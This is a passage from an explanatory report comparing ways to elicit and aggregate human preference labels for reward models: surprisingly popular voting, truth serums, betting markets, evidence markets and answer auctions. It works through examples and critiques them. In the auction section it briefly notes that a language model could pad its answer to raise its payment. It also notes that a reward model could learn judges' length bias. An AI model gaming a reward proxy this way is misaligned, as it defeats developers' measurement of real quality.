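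A small study may also miss a real gain. In Prelec and colleagues' simulations, majority voting was already right 86% of the time. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the new rule's advantage was statistically significant in only 40% of simulated studies.

### From pairs to rankings

The original method asks people to predict what share of votes each possible answer will get. This is impractical for rankings, because even five answers can be ranked in 120 ways. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead ask each person to vote for one ranking and predict which ranking will be most common. They then apply the rule to each pair of answers.

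For items $a$ and $b$, let $f(a)$ be the share of people who rank $a$ higher, and $g(b \mid a)$ the average chance those people give to someone else ranking $b$ higher. Item $a$ wins if

$$f(a)\,g(b \mid a) > f(b)\,g(a \mid b)$$

Each side of the inequality is the size of one group times the disagreement it expects. In the geocaching example, this gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the fluent answer and 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.27 for the clumsy one, so the clumsy one wins. For a single pair, the test is the same as comparing the votes with the average prediction.

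A predicted ranking has no probabilities, so the method fills them in with two constants. Hosseini and colleagues chose these by testing many values against the known answers to 15 of their 60 questions, so a developer would need some questions with known answers to set up the method.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) extended the approach to 36 items, with five shown in each question. The more accurate of its two versions applies the surprisingly popular rule within each group of five, then merges the resulting rankings with a voting rule such as Borda or Copeland.

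### SP-Rank

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, January 2026) released a dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 people on Mechanical Turk, who ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. The nine response formats differed in how much of a ranking people gave as their own vote and how much as a prediction of others' votes. Two formats asked for no prediction, so only about 8,800 responses contain both a vote and a prediction.

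The table shows the Kendall correlation between the merged ranking and the true one, averaged over the three subjects. In each cell, the first figure is based on votes alone and the second on votes and predictions. The maximin voting rule scores each item by its worst head-to-head result.

| Items shown | Vote | Prediction | Borda | Copeland | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.08 → 0.40 | 0.13 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.62 |
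| 4 | Top item | Top item | 0.11 → 0.21 | 0.11 → 0.26 | 0.41 → 0.38 |
| 5 | Top three | Full ranking | 0.02 → 0.70 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.41 → 0.92 |
| 5 | Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.03 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.86 |
| 5 | Top item | Top item | 0.11 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

Under Borda with full rankings of four items, the method raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 54% to 70%. With top-three votes and predicted rankings of five, the share rises from 51% to 85%. Hosseini and colleagues claim consistent gains across all formats and voting rules, but under maximin the method does slightly worse than votes alone in two cases. Both cases use the simplest format, in which people name only their own top item and the one they expect to be most popular.

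### How far to trust the gains

SP-Rank probably reuses the data from the 2021 and 2024 studies, so it is probably not a new test of the method. The 2021 study had 720 participants and 7,200 responses, and the 2024 study had 432 participants and 5,184 responses. Together they match SP-Rank's totals of 1,152 participants and 12,384 responses, and the designs match too.

The starting point is also very low, since a Borda correlation of 0.02 to 0.11 means the votes alone contained almost no usable information. Hosseini and colleagues likewise found in 2021 that individual votes and predictions were each about as accurate as random guesses. Participants earned 50 cents for finishing the survey and another 50 cents for remembering one of their own replies. Neither payment depended on accuracy, so they had little reason to think hard about their votes or predictions. Professional annotators' votes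 might be more accurate on their own, which would leave less room for improvement.

Maximin is a much stronger baseline, but its results are odd. With votes alone it scores between 0.36 and 0.42 in every format, although Borda and Copeland recover little from the same votes. This is hard to explain given the design of the questions. In the five-item data, the items in each question were spaced six places apart in the true order of 36. People therefore compared items 1, 7 and 13 with each other but never with items 2, 8 or 14, and no chain of comparisons connects the two sets.

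Even if every group of five were ranked perfectly, a merged ranking could at best sort the 36 items into six blocks of six. The order within each block, which covers 90 of the 630 pairs, would be left to chance, so the expected correlation would be 0.86. Under maximin, at least 30 of the items would tie on zero, so the expected correlation would be at most 0.29. The best reported maximin result is 0.92, which is well above that limit.

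SP-Rank's published algorithm breaks ties at random, which can't produce such a high score. Perhaps the software left tied items in their input order, and that order was close to the true one. That would also explain why maximin scores about 0.40 whatever the votes are.

The results within each group of five avoid the merging problem, and the reported gains are just as large. With top-three votes and predicted rankings, the correlation rises from 0.02 to 0.86 under Borda. But these results may depend on the constants that turn predicted rankings into probabilities. In Hosseini and colleagues' 2024 version, people who vote for the first item in a pair and expect others to agree count as predicting 55% agreement, while people who do the same for the second item count as predicting 90%. If everyone expects others to agree with them, the first item needs just over 18% of the votes to win.

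Sixteen people answered each question in that study. Suppose they all voted by tossing a coin, and each had an 80% chance of predicting that others would agree. The first item would then win about 83% of the time. If the software usually listed the better item first, random clicking could produce a ranking that looked accurate. Hosseini and colleagues report that any constants within the permitted ranges would work, which counts against this explanation. Rerunning the analysis with constants of 0.55 and 0.45, which treat both items alike, would show whether it is right.

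The theory gives little reason to expect the method to work with so few responses. Hosseini and colleagues prove that it recovers the right order of a small group of items if there are enough responses and the experts are numerous and accurate enough. To guarantee this with 95% probability for five items, their formula requires at least 1,950 responses per question. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the proof shows that this number is sufficient, not that it's necessary. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) acknowledges that it isn't yet fully understood when the ranking version recovers the truth, or how many votes it needs.

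The earlier studies also contain less favourable results. In the 2021 study, the method beat all six conventional voting rules at identifying the most populous country and the highest-grossing film, but not at identifying the most expensive painting. In the 2024 study, the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares chains of majority contests, used only votes but matched the weaker of the two versions that also used predictions. The comparison in SP-Rank does not include the Schulze method.

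SP-Rank's authors suggest using the data to train reward models, but their benchmarks don't include one.

### Surprise on questions of taste

SP-Rank describes paintings as its most subjective topic, but the questions were about auction prices, which are recorded facts. On a real question of taste, the minority may not know anything the majority has missed.

If 60% of annotators prefer answer B to answer A about the cough, but they predicted on average that 75% would, the rule chooses A. This result shows only that more people prefer A than the group expected. A reward model trained on it would favour the smaller group because annotators had underestimated its size. If the developer published the vote shares and asked a similar group again, the predictions would become accurate and neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

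The truth serum works better for questions of taste, because the payment doesn't assume that one answer is right. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, present it as a way to ask about private matters such as opinions, tastes and behaviour. It also removes the incentive to lie that agreement payments create in divided groups. If everyone knows that opinion is split 60–40 and predicts that split, both answers score log 1, or zero, so an annotator earns the same by lying as by answering honestly.

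Weaver and Prelec tested the payment in several studies, mainly by asking people what they recognised. People answering such questions are tempted to claim to know more than they do. Annotators are more likely to be tempted to skip the reading, so a developer would have to test the payment on comparisons before relying on it.

### False predictions

The second question gives dishonest annotators another way to influence the result. Prelec and colleagues warn that someone could help an option win by predicting too low a share for it. In the geocaching example with 100 annotators, 19 supporters of the fluent answer could do this without changing their votes. If they predict that 1% will choose it instead of 80%, the average prediction falls from 75% to just under 60%, and the fluent answer becomes surprisingly popular.

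If the liars also vote falsely, even fewer are needed. Nine annotators who know the clumsy answer is right could make the fluent one win by voting for it and predicting that nobody would choose it. In a group of five annotators split 3–2, one supporter of the fluent answer could change the result with a false prediction alone.

Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the truth serum, which penalises bad predictions. At a dollar per unit, predicting 1% instead of answering honestly costs each of the 19 liars $1.99. But their low predictions also make the fluent answer look more surprising, which earns everyone who chose it an extra 83 cents. Even with that bonus, the 19 liars lose about $22 between them. But if all 60 supporters of the fluent answer pooled their pay, the group would gain $12, at the expense of the 40 who were right.

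## Designing a betting market for preference judgements

Under the truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule, people forecast a vote in which they also take part. In most betting markets, traders instead bet on a verdict that someone else will give after trading closes, and the closing price serves as the combined judgement. The developer has to decide what the bets are about, how to set prices when few people trade, and who gives the verdict.

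### The contract and the automated bookmaker

For each pair of answers, the developer sells two contracts. One pays $1 if the judges prefer answer A, and the other pays $1 if they prefer answer B. An annotator who thinks A has a 70% chance should buy the first contract at any price below 70 cents.

On an ordinary exchange, this annotator would need to find a seller, and a comparison between two chatbot answers might not attract one. In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson proposed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), an automated bookmaker that always quotes a price. It counts the contracts sold so far, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and uses a cost function:

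$$C(q_A,q_B) = b\,\log\!\big(e^{q_A/b}+e^{q_B/b}\big)$$

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase increases $C$. The price of A at any moment is the slope of $C$ as $q_A$ rises:

$$p_A=\frac{e^{q_A/b}}{e^{q_A/b}+e^{q_B/b}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{b}\right)$$

The liquidity $b$ determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose $b$ is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so each contract costs 50 cents and $C$ is 69.31. The annotator who believes A has a 70% chance keeps buying until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes 84.7 contracts. $C$ has then risen to 120.40, so the annotator pays $51.08, or about 60 cents per contract. The annotator gains $33.65 if the judges prefer A and loses the $51.08 if they prefer B.

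The next table shows why this annotator should stop at 70 cents.

| Price at which the annotator stops | Profit if A wins | Profit if B wins | Average profit if A's chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $18.23 | −$22.31 | $6.07 |
| 70 cents | $33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
| 80 cents | $47.00 | −$91.63 | $5.41 |
| 90 cents | $58.78 | −$160.94 | −$7.14 |

The profit is always $b \log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the actual winner's probabilities before and after the trade. The LMSR is therefore a proper scoring rule that pays each person for improving on the previous forecast. An annotator with \$10 to spend could not move the price past 55 cents.

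Suppose a second annotator thinks A's chance is 60%, and buys 44.2 B contracts for $15.42 to bring A's price down to 60 cents. If A wins, the developer pays the first annotator's profit of $33.65 and keeps the second's $15.42, a net cost of $18.23. One trader would have earned the same amount by moving A's price directly from 50 to 60 cents. The developer's cost depends only on the first and last prices, so it cannot exceed $100 \log 2$, or $69.31. With $n$ possible winners, the limit is $b \log n$.

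A developer would want a much smaller $b$ for a single comparison, but it must be large enough to pay annotators for their reading time. Suppose each annotator's impression matches the eventual verdict 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first annotator to read the answers expects to earn $0.082b$ and the fifth only $0.046b$, because earlier trades have already moved the price. A $b$ of about $10.30 would cover the fifth reader's 47 cents of extra reading time. The five would then earn about $3.20 in total on average, or 64 cents each. These payments look small next to those for peer prediction, but the first reader would have to risk $5.25 on one comparison, which is half an hour's pay.

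### Turning a price into a reward

The developer can use the closing price as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 that replaces the usual "chosen" and "rejected". For a price $p$, the reward model's training loss on the pair is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The price replaces the vote share used in ordinary fitting, so on a single pair a price of 70 cents gives A a score 0.847 higher than B's. This difference equals the number of contracts the first annotator bought divided by 100, because the LMSR and the Bradley–Terry model use the same logistic curve.

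The meaning of the label depends on the contract's wording. If 60% of a population prefers B to A, a contract on one randomly selected judge's choice should trade at 60 cents for B. A contract on the majority vote of 25 randomly selected judges should trade at about 85 cents, because that is the chance that most of them choose B. The first price gives a reward gap of 0.41 and the second a gap of 1.7. A developer who wants to estimate the share of people who prefer each answer should therefore use a contract on a single judge's choice, or one that pays out in proportion to the panel's votes.

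Good prices on each pair don't determine how to combine the pairs, and the wording of the contract in effect sets the voting rule. For the cough answers, contracts on a random judge's choice between two answers would price A at 40 cents against B and nearly $1 against C, and B at 60 cents against C. A reward model fitted to those prices would reproduce the Borda order and put A first. If the developer instead ran one market on which of the three answers a random judge likes best, B would trade at 60 cents, A at 40 and C near zero, so B would come first.

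### Ways to decide which bets pay

In a betting market on preference judgements, somebody has to produce the outcome that settles the bets, whereas an election or football match produces one without the bookmaker's help. Traders who want to make money have to predict that outcome, regardless of which answer they prefer.

| Resolution | What traders have reason to predict | Who could influence the outcome |
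|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on a random sample of pairs | The experts' verdict, including their habits | The experts, and anyone who can bribe or lobby them |
| Later vote by other annotators | The voters' choice, including common mistakes | Voters who hold bets, or groups who vote together |
| Measured outcome | The measurement, such as the share of users who click "helpful" | Users, bots and whoever designs the measurement |
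| Last trader's report | What later traders will conclude | Traders near the end, and anyone who trades under several names |
| Submitted evidence | Which answer the accepted evidence will favour | People who submit evidence, and whoever checks it |

### Judging only a sample

Expert panels are expensive, but they don't need to judge every pair. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when there is only some chance of checking the forecast, because that chance scales every expected payment by the same factor. Suppose a panel charges $20 per verdict and the market covers 1,000 pairs. The developer closes trading, draws 50 pairs at random, pays the panel $1,000 to judge them and refunds the bets on the other 950. Since nobody knows beforehand which pairs the panel will judge, traders have reason to bet honestly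 on all of them.

A bet now has only a 5% chance of counting, so the developer has to raise $b$ twentyfold to keep the same reward for reading. The average cost stays the same, but the first reader's stake on one comparison rises from $5.25 to about $105. The developer could lend traders the stakes, but people who can lose only borrowed money may gamble with it.

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an exploratory project that used an expert in a similar way. A small crowd of forecasters predicted the judgements of one trusted researcher, in the hope that such forecasts could cover many more questions than the researcher had time for.

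Hanson goes further in a blog post, *Markets that explain via markets to pick a best*, by using the judge only once. People submit candidates for a prize, each with a deposit, and traders bet on which candidate will win. At a random moment near the end, the organiser makes two draws from the candidates, using each one's price as its chance of selection, and shows the pair to the judge. The winner gets the prize unless an earlier contestant shows that it is mostly a copy of their entry. This rule deals with near-copies, which distort Borda counts.

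Hanson designed the method to find one good candidate, and its prices would make poor soft labels. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and both trade at 50 cents. There is a 25% chance that both of the organiser's draws are A and a 50% chance that the judge sees one of each, so A wins 60% of the time and is underpriced. But when traders buy A, they raise its price and make the organiser more likely to draw it. At 60 cents, its chance of winning is almost 70%. That chance stays above the price until the price reaches $1, so a 70–30 preference ends up priced as if it were unanimous.

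With more candidates, any candidate whose price stays above zero once trading settles must win exactly half the time against a candidate drawn at random from the market. The options in a maximal lottery meet the same condition.

A co-author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, apparently its lead author Paul Christiano, commented under the post that Hanson's procedure was quite similar to the paper's method, apart from the rule about copies. In both, a costly judge compares a few pairs, and cheaper predictors (traders in Hanson's version, a reward model in RLHF) predict the judge's choices on the rest. He saw a strong general correspondence between market mechanisms and training methods. He also noted that both share a weakness because they need a trusted judge, while in the long run people would want to use them for questions that no trusted judge can answer.

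### Guessing the judges' taste

Settling the market by a later vote of ordinary annotators costs less than using an expert panel, but it can push the price toward the wrong answer. In the geocaching example, 60% of annotators choose a fluent answer that is wrong. If a panel looks up the rules, a trader who knows them can profit by backing the correct but clumsy answer. If a majority of 25 ordinary annotators decides, the same trader would lose about $38 on average by pushing the clumsy answer's price from 50 to 70 cents with $b$ at 100, and would do better to back the fluent answer.

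Lehmann uses an image-labelling game to describe the same problem with paying people for agreement. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Economists call this a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

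Experts also have biases, and a market can make the labels follow them more closely. Suppose a panel picks the longer answer 65% of the time when two answers are equally good. If it judges 5% of 10,000 pairs, traders see 500 verdicts, enough to detect the bias. They would then pay more for long answers, and the reward model would learn to prefer longer answers even on pairs the panel never saw. One reader of Hanson's post similarly objected that the market would find the explanation a judge considers most satisfying instead of the most informative one.

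Guessing the judges' taste is harmless when that taste is what the developer wants to measure. In the choice between a gold and a silver necklace, the developer wants to know what the product's users prefer, so it can draw judges at random from those users and reward traders who predict their answers well. On questions of fact, the developer can ask judges to check sources and record what they found, so that traders gain more from checking the facts than from studying the judges.

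The developer also has to keep judges out of the market. If a panel of five is split 2–2 and the last member holds the 84.7 contracts from the example, voting for A is worth $84.73 to that person.

### Bets on measured outcomes

Another way to avoid a panel is to have people bet on something the developer can count, such as the share of users who mark an answer as helpful. The bettors may rely too heavily on what they expected beforehand. Suppose 90% of answers get an approval rating above 60%. An annotator who likes a particular answer puts its chance of passing 60% at 95%, and one who dislikes it puts the chance at 75%. If they can only bet at even odds on whether the answer will pass 60%, both bet that it will, so the developer can't tell from the bets which annotator liked it.

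*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) solves this by having people bet on relative performance. In its threshold bet, the annotator picks either the answer they read or another one drawn at random, and wins a prize if that answer passes 60%. The annotator who likes the answer compares 95% with 90% and backs it, while the one who dislikes it compares 75% with 90% and backs the random one. The choice therefore reveals their opinion. In a top–flop bet, the annotator predicts whether the answer they read will be rated higher or lower than a random one.

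The proofs need two main assumptions. Before reading, the annotator must expect the same of every answer in the set. An answer's rating must also be more closely related to the annotator's opinion of it than other answers' ratings are. The top–flop bet also requires the ratings to be independent. Unlike in most of the payment schemes described so far, traders don't have to be neutral about risk, because everyone prefers a better chance of the same prize. The rating can be biased, as long as the bias doesn't cancel or reverse the rating's relationship with the annotator's opinion.

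The first assumption fails if annotators recognise which model wrote an answer and know that it usually does well. Baillon and Xu give the example of a set of films that mixes blockbusters with independent productions. For language models, the developer would have to compare answers from the same model to prompts of similar difficulty.

These bets also need a large prize to make reading worthwhile. The example's figures are consistent only if three-quarters of annotators like the answer. Someone who bets without reading then wins 90% of the time and someone who reads wins 93.75%, so the prize must be about $12.50 to cover 47 cents of reading time. A threshold that only half the answers pass would usually widen the gap between the two win rates.

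Baillon and Xu also describe a version in which other people's bets determine the ratings, so no outside event is needed. They prove that honest betting is an equilibrium but don't rule out others. If a real measurement decides the bets instead, it has to record something the developer wants more of. For example, if longer conversations count as success, traders will favour answers that keep people talking.

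### Letting the last trader settle the market

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs no outside verdict. Each person trades once and sees all the earlier prices. After every trade, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last trader's report settles the earlier bets. If that report gives A an 80% chance, each A contract pays 80 cents. The annotator who bought 84.7 of them for $51.08 would collect $67.78 and gain $16.70. If the last report were 50%, the same annotator would lose $8.72.

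The last trader has seen everyone else's forecast as well as the answers, so their report should be better informed than any earlier one. But earlier traders can influence that report, and they earn more when it confidently agrees with their own. With $b$ at 100, moving the price from 50 to 70 cents earns $8.23 if the last report is 70%, but moving it to 90 cents earns $36.81 if the last report is 90%. A trader might therefore exaggerate and hope that others follow.

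To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last $k$ traders a flat fee, so that at least $k$ people trade between anyone who bets and the report that settles the bet. Each brings new information, which dilutes the effect of an earlier exaggeration. They prove that the gap between a trader's own belief and the final report that trader should expect is at most

$$\frac{1-2\eta}{4\,\eta\,(1-\eta)}\,(1-\delta)^k$$

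where $\eta$ is the smallest chance of any impression an annotator might form, and $1-\delta$ measures how similar those chances are whether A or B is really better. If annotators form the right impression 70% of the time, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $1-\delta$ is 0.917. Keeping the gap below one percentage point then takes 45 further traders.

Fewer are enough if annotators can only think "A" or "B", because a lie then has to be a complete reversal. Another of their formulas gives $k = 6$ in that case. But people have degrees of preference, and slight exaggerations are harder to deter. A typical preference dataset has between one and five annotators per pair.

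Nobody knows in advance who will be last. If the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing after each trade and $k$ is 6, every trader has an 82% chance of being paid according to the final report. That gives them reason to work even though some will get the flat fee. A developer with a few trusted annotators could instead have them trade last.

The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral, start with the same beliefs and draw independent information about a common truth. If all traders leave the price unchanged, they earn nothing, which makes the most obvious uninformative equilibrium unattractive. However, traders can still coordinate on answer length. If everyone expects everyone else to report 90% for the longer answer, the first trader earns $36.81 and the rest earn nothing, but anyone who honestly disagrees loses money. Srinivasan and colleagues report no empirical tests, which they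 call the most important next step.

### Settling bets with evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the last trader's opinion with evidence that traders submit. Its main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. Traders can buy contracts, submit test questions with answers, or both. Once the market has collected a fixed number of questions, each model's score $\theta$ is the share it answered correctly. The market then draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta/\tau}$.

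Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes the evidence matter more. If one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60, the first wins 73% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1 but only 52% of the time when $\tau$ is 1.

A trader who has bet on one model might hide questions that it gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding questions can change the models' winning probabilities by a total of at most the trader's share of the questions divided by $\tau$. With two models and a trader who holds 10 of the 100 questions, a $\tau$ of 1 limits the change to five percentage points for each model. A $\tau$ of 0.1 raises the limit to 50 points, which is too loose to be much use. But with a $\tau$ of 1, a model that answered every question correctly would beat one that answered none correctly only 73% of the time.

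They accept that this makes the outcome less sharp and suggest that the organiser can look at the scores directly. If the organiser uses the scores, the market is mainly a way to pay people for good questions, which it does by lowering $b$ as evidence accumulates. A trader who submits evidence without changing the price earns, on average, the fall in $b$ times the entropy of the price, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. If $b$ falls from 100 to 95, the trader earns an average of $3.47 when the price is 50 cents and $1.63 when it is 90 cents.

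The theorem covers traders who hide evidence they already have, but not traders who create new evidence to favour their bets. Suppose a trader who has bet on model A writes 40 questions that only A can answer, and A and B each answer half of the other 60. A then scores 70% and B 30%, so A's chance of winning is 60% when $\tau$ is 1 and 98% when $\tau$ is 0.1. These 40 questions could all be relevant, correct and original, and the suggested quality measure scores questions highest when only one model gets them right.

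The market also needs a way to check evidence. Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction for this because the people checking it may hold bets of their own. They propose that a language model decide which evidence to accept, and that traders who disagree put up money to have it review the decision. If a trader's challenge changes the decision, the trader gets the money back with a small reward, and otherwise loses it. They admit that the language model remains a central point of failure.

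Evidence would help most in comparing two answers when the facts are in dispute. For example, a trader could win the geocaching bet by submitting the page that contains the rule. Traders probably couldn't submit anything to show that silver makes a better gift than gold, because that is a matter of taste.

### Betting on changes to the reward model

A market on every pair requires thousands of small bets, although many traders will know something more general, such as that annotators dislike padding. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, let people bet on the model itself. The operator publishes the current model $w$, and a trader can replace it with a modified version $w'$ by putting down a deposit. When trading closes, the operator reveals test data $X$ and measures each version's prediction error $L$. The trader's profit is

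$$L(w;X) - L(w';X)$$

A trader who reduces the error makes money, and one who increases it pays.

Suppose the model is a reward model and the error is its average log loss on 1,000 held-out comparisons. The operator pays $1,000 per unit.

| Version | Log loss | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, which predicts 50% for every pair | 0.693 | – |
| First trader adds a penalty for padding | 0.60 | $93 |
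| Second trader adds a check on citations | 0.55 | $50 |
| Third trader adds a bonus for bullet points | 0.57 | −$20 |

The operator pays $123 in total, which is $1,000 times the improvement from 0.693 to 0.57. As with the LMSR, the payments for intermediate steps cancel, and the operator can lose at most $693. Abernethy and Frongillo show that automated bookmakers of this kind are special cases of their mechanism.

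They designed the market as an alternative to contests such as the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting film ratings. In that contest, neither a 9.9% improvement nor second place earned anything, and teams had reason to keep their methods secret. In the market, each person builds on the latest version and earns money for even a small improvement.

For preference data, the test comparisons settle the bets, so traders again have to predict the taste of whoever judged those comparisons. Anyone who can see or influence the test labels could make money without improving the model. The operator would also need new test data for each round. Traders must also be able to work out which change to the model is most profitable, a condition that Abernethy and Frongillo call tractable trading. They show how to build the market for problems such as linear regression,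 which are far simpler than training a reward model with billions of parameters.

### Separating wants from forecasts

Sometimes people's preferences and their knowledge both matter. Three of the five annotators prefer the blunt answer about the cough, but the developer may also care whether it persuades readers to see a doctor. If the developer asks only which answer is better, annotators will mix their preferences with their predictions. If the developer asks for votes and forecasts separately, someone who likes the blunt answer might exaggerate its medical benefits in their forecast, and someone who has bet on those benefits might vote for the answer so that their bet pays out.

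*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) proposes a two-stage process that limits both temptations. Participants first forecast how each option would affect people outside the group, using a prediction market or a similar betting scheme. They then buy votes for the options they want. One vote costs one unit of money, two cost four and ten cost a hundred, so somebody who cares twice as much has reason to buy roughly twice as many. The mechanism also adds votes to represent the forecast effects on outsiders, then draws the winner at random, with better odds for options that have more votes.

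The random draw lets the mechanism ensure that nobody can raise their expected winnings by voting for an option they have bet on. When an option wins, the mechanism divides the payments for forecasts about it by the probability that it would win. Forecasts about an option with an 80% chance pay 1.25 times the normal amount if it wins, and forecasts about one with a 20% chance pay five times the normal amount, so the average payment is the same whatever the vote. This works only if every option has some chance of winning, so the developer must occasionally adopt the less popular answer.

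The mechanism protects the forecasts from the votes by setting stakes large enough that a participant would lose more by distorting a forecast than they could gain from the decision. Monroe and Waggoner prove that with two options, the share of total welfare lost shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-2/5}$, where $T$ is the total welfare divided by the most that any one person could value an option. Making $T$ 32 times larger cuts their bound on the loss to a quarter. Participants still have some reason to misreport at both stages, but the forecasts stay close to honest.

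The first stage needs an effect that someone can eventually measure, such as the share of readers who book an appointment. The vote can then handle differences in taste that measurement would not settle.

### Auctions for answers

Auctions also price preference data, but they price the answers rather than anyone's judgement of them. In *VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024), four language models answer the same prompt, and the developer buys the best two answers for the training data. The method adapts the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

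Zhang and Duan assume that longer answers are better, and pay both winners according to the length of the second-longest answer. With answers of 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), both winners are paid for 300 tokens. The runner-up could then pad its answer to 390 tokens and be paid for 390, so the payment loses the property that makes bidders in second-price auctions bid honestly. Their experiment didn't test for this, because they used existing GPT-4 scores as the bids and assumed the scores were truthful.

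## How accurate betting markets are and what it costs to move them

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on prices set by human traders. One of the closest proposals, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), suggests using market prices to train models that forecast events. It recommends combining prices with actual outcomes, because a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market. Zhang and Duan tested an auction for preference data but did not use its prices as labels. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from other fields, and markets in consumer taste are the most similar.

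### Trading in product ideas

In *Securities Trading of Concepts (STOC)*, Dahan, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran eleven markets in which students and executives traded shares in bicycle pumps, laptop bags, cars and video games. Each market had between 16 and 62 traders and lasted less than an hour. The organisers valued everyone's shares at the market's own prices, not by a panel's later verdict, so traders did best by guessing what the others would pay. Dahan and colleagues accept that this makes their markets Keynesian beauty contests.

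The prices still matched surveys of taste fairly well. Four of the markets covered the same eight cars, and their prices correlated at 0.72 to 0.97 with an online test of which cars people liked. When the test also included what the cars cost, the correlations fell to between −0.10 and 0.31. None of the four markets significantly predicted the cars' sales over the next six years. The highest correlation with sales was 0.52, while survey methods that included cost had correlations of 0.42 to 0.63, which weren't significant either. With only eight cars, a true correlation anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9 could plausibly produce a result of 0.52, so we can't tell from these figures which method predicts sales better.

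Similar groups of people usually produced similar prices for the same products, with two exceptions. Prices in a market with only 16 executives differed from those in the other three car markets, and two groups who traded the same eight video games produced almost unrelated prices. The video game prices probably reflected a real difference between the groups, because their own preferences had a correlation of just 0.02. The way products were presented also affected accuracy. Prices for eight laptop bags predicted sales in a simulated shop well when traders saw simple pictures of the bags, but not when they saw the bags described in a table.

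In the three video-game markets, traders filled in surveys before trading. They divided 100 points among the games according to their own taste, then did the same according to what they thought the others liked. The surveys make it possible to compare the market with the much simpler method of averaging people's guesses about each other.

| Video-game market | Correlation of average guess with average preference | Correlation of market price with average preference |
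|---|---|---|
| First | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Second | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The survey did better every time. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the survey, because people's guesses about others lean towards their own taste and the same people supplied both sets of answers. But a developer who wants to know what a group of annotators prefers can ask them directly, and these results give little reason to add a market.

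Dahan and colleagues argue that markets need fewer people than surveys, because each trader estimates the whole group's preferences instead of reporting only their own. This works only if traders know what people outside the market like. If they know only their own preferences, the price can't be a better guide to the wider population than a survey of the same traders.

The stronger argument for markets is that they can cover many items. Dahan, Soukhoroukova and Spann (2011) had 116 students and then 63 company employees trade 56 smartphone features and models in about an hour. A survey covering that many would be tiring, but in the market nobody had to evaluate every item, and most participants said they enjoyed trading more than answering questions. The researchers recommend such markets for initial screening and use other methods to study the items that remain. They give no correlations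 between prices and surveys, and their check against real products is loose. Phones launched in the following two years had most of the features that traders favoured, such as a colour display and a small case.

### Questions that events settle

Much of the evidence on whether market prices predict outcomes comes from elections. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a study by Berg and colleagues that compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls across five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and its average error on the eve of an election was 1.33 percentage points. Raw polls are easy to beat, though, because they measure how people would vote today rather than forecast the result.

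Statistically combined forecasts are a harder benchmark for betting markets to beat. The website Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users, without any trading. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, has slightly worse Brier scores (a measure based on squared error) than Metaculus. Manifold's prices are still well calibrated, and events priced near 40% happen about 40% of the time. But the two sites have different users, so the gap in their scores doesn't isolate the effect of trading.

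Markets on whether scientific findings will replicate are more like preference labelling, because specialists judge many separate questions. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 2015 study of such markets by Dreber and colleagues as one where prices predicted at least as well as alternatives such as expert polls. However, replication attempts give these markets a measured result, and most comparisons between chatbot answers don't have one.

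A market adds little when annotators are equally reliable. If five of them trade in turn, the closing price favours whichever answer most of them thought was better, so it is right exactly as often as a majority vote. A market does better when some annotators know they are better informed. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other four 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, but if everyone bets according to their true accuracy, the market price would favour the expert's answer and be right 90% of the time. The expert also needs enough money to outweigh the other four. Maresca cites a result by Wolfers and Zitzewitz that, under a standard assumption about risk, the price equals the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their budgets.

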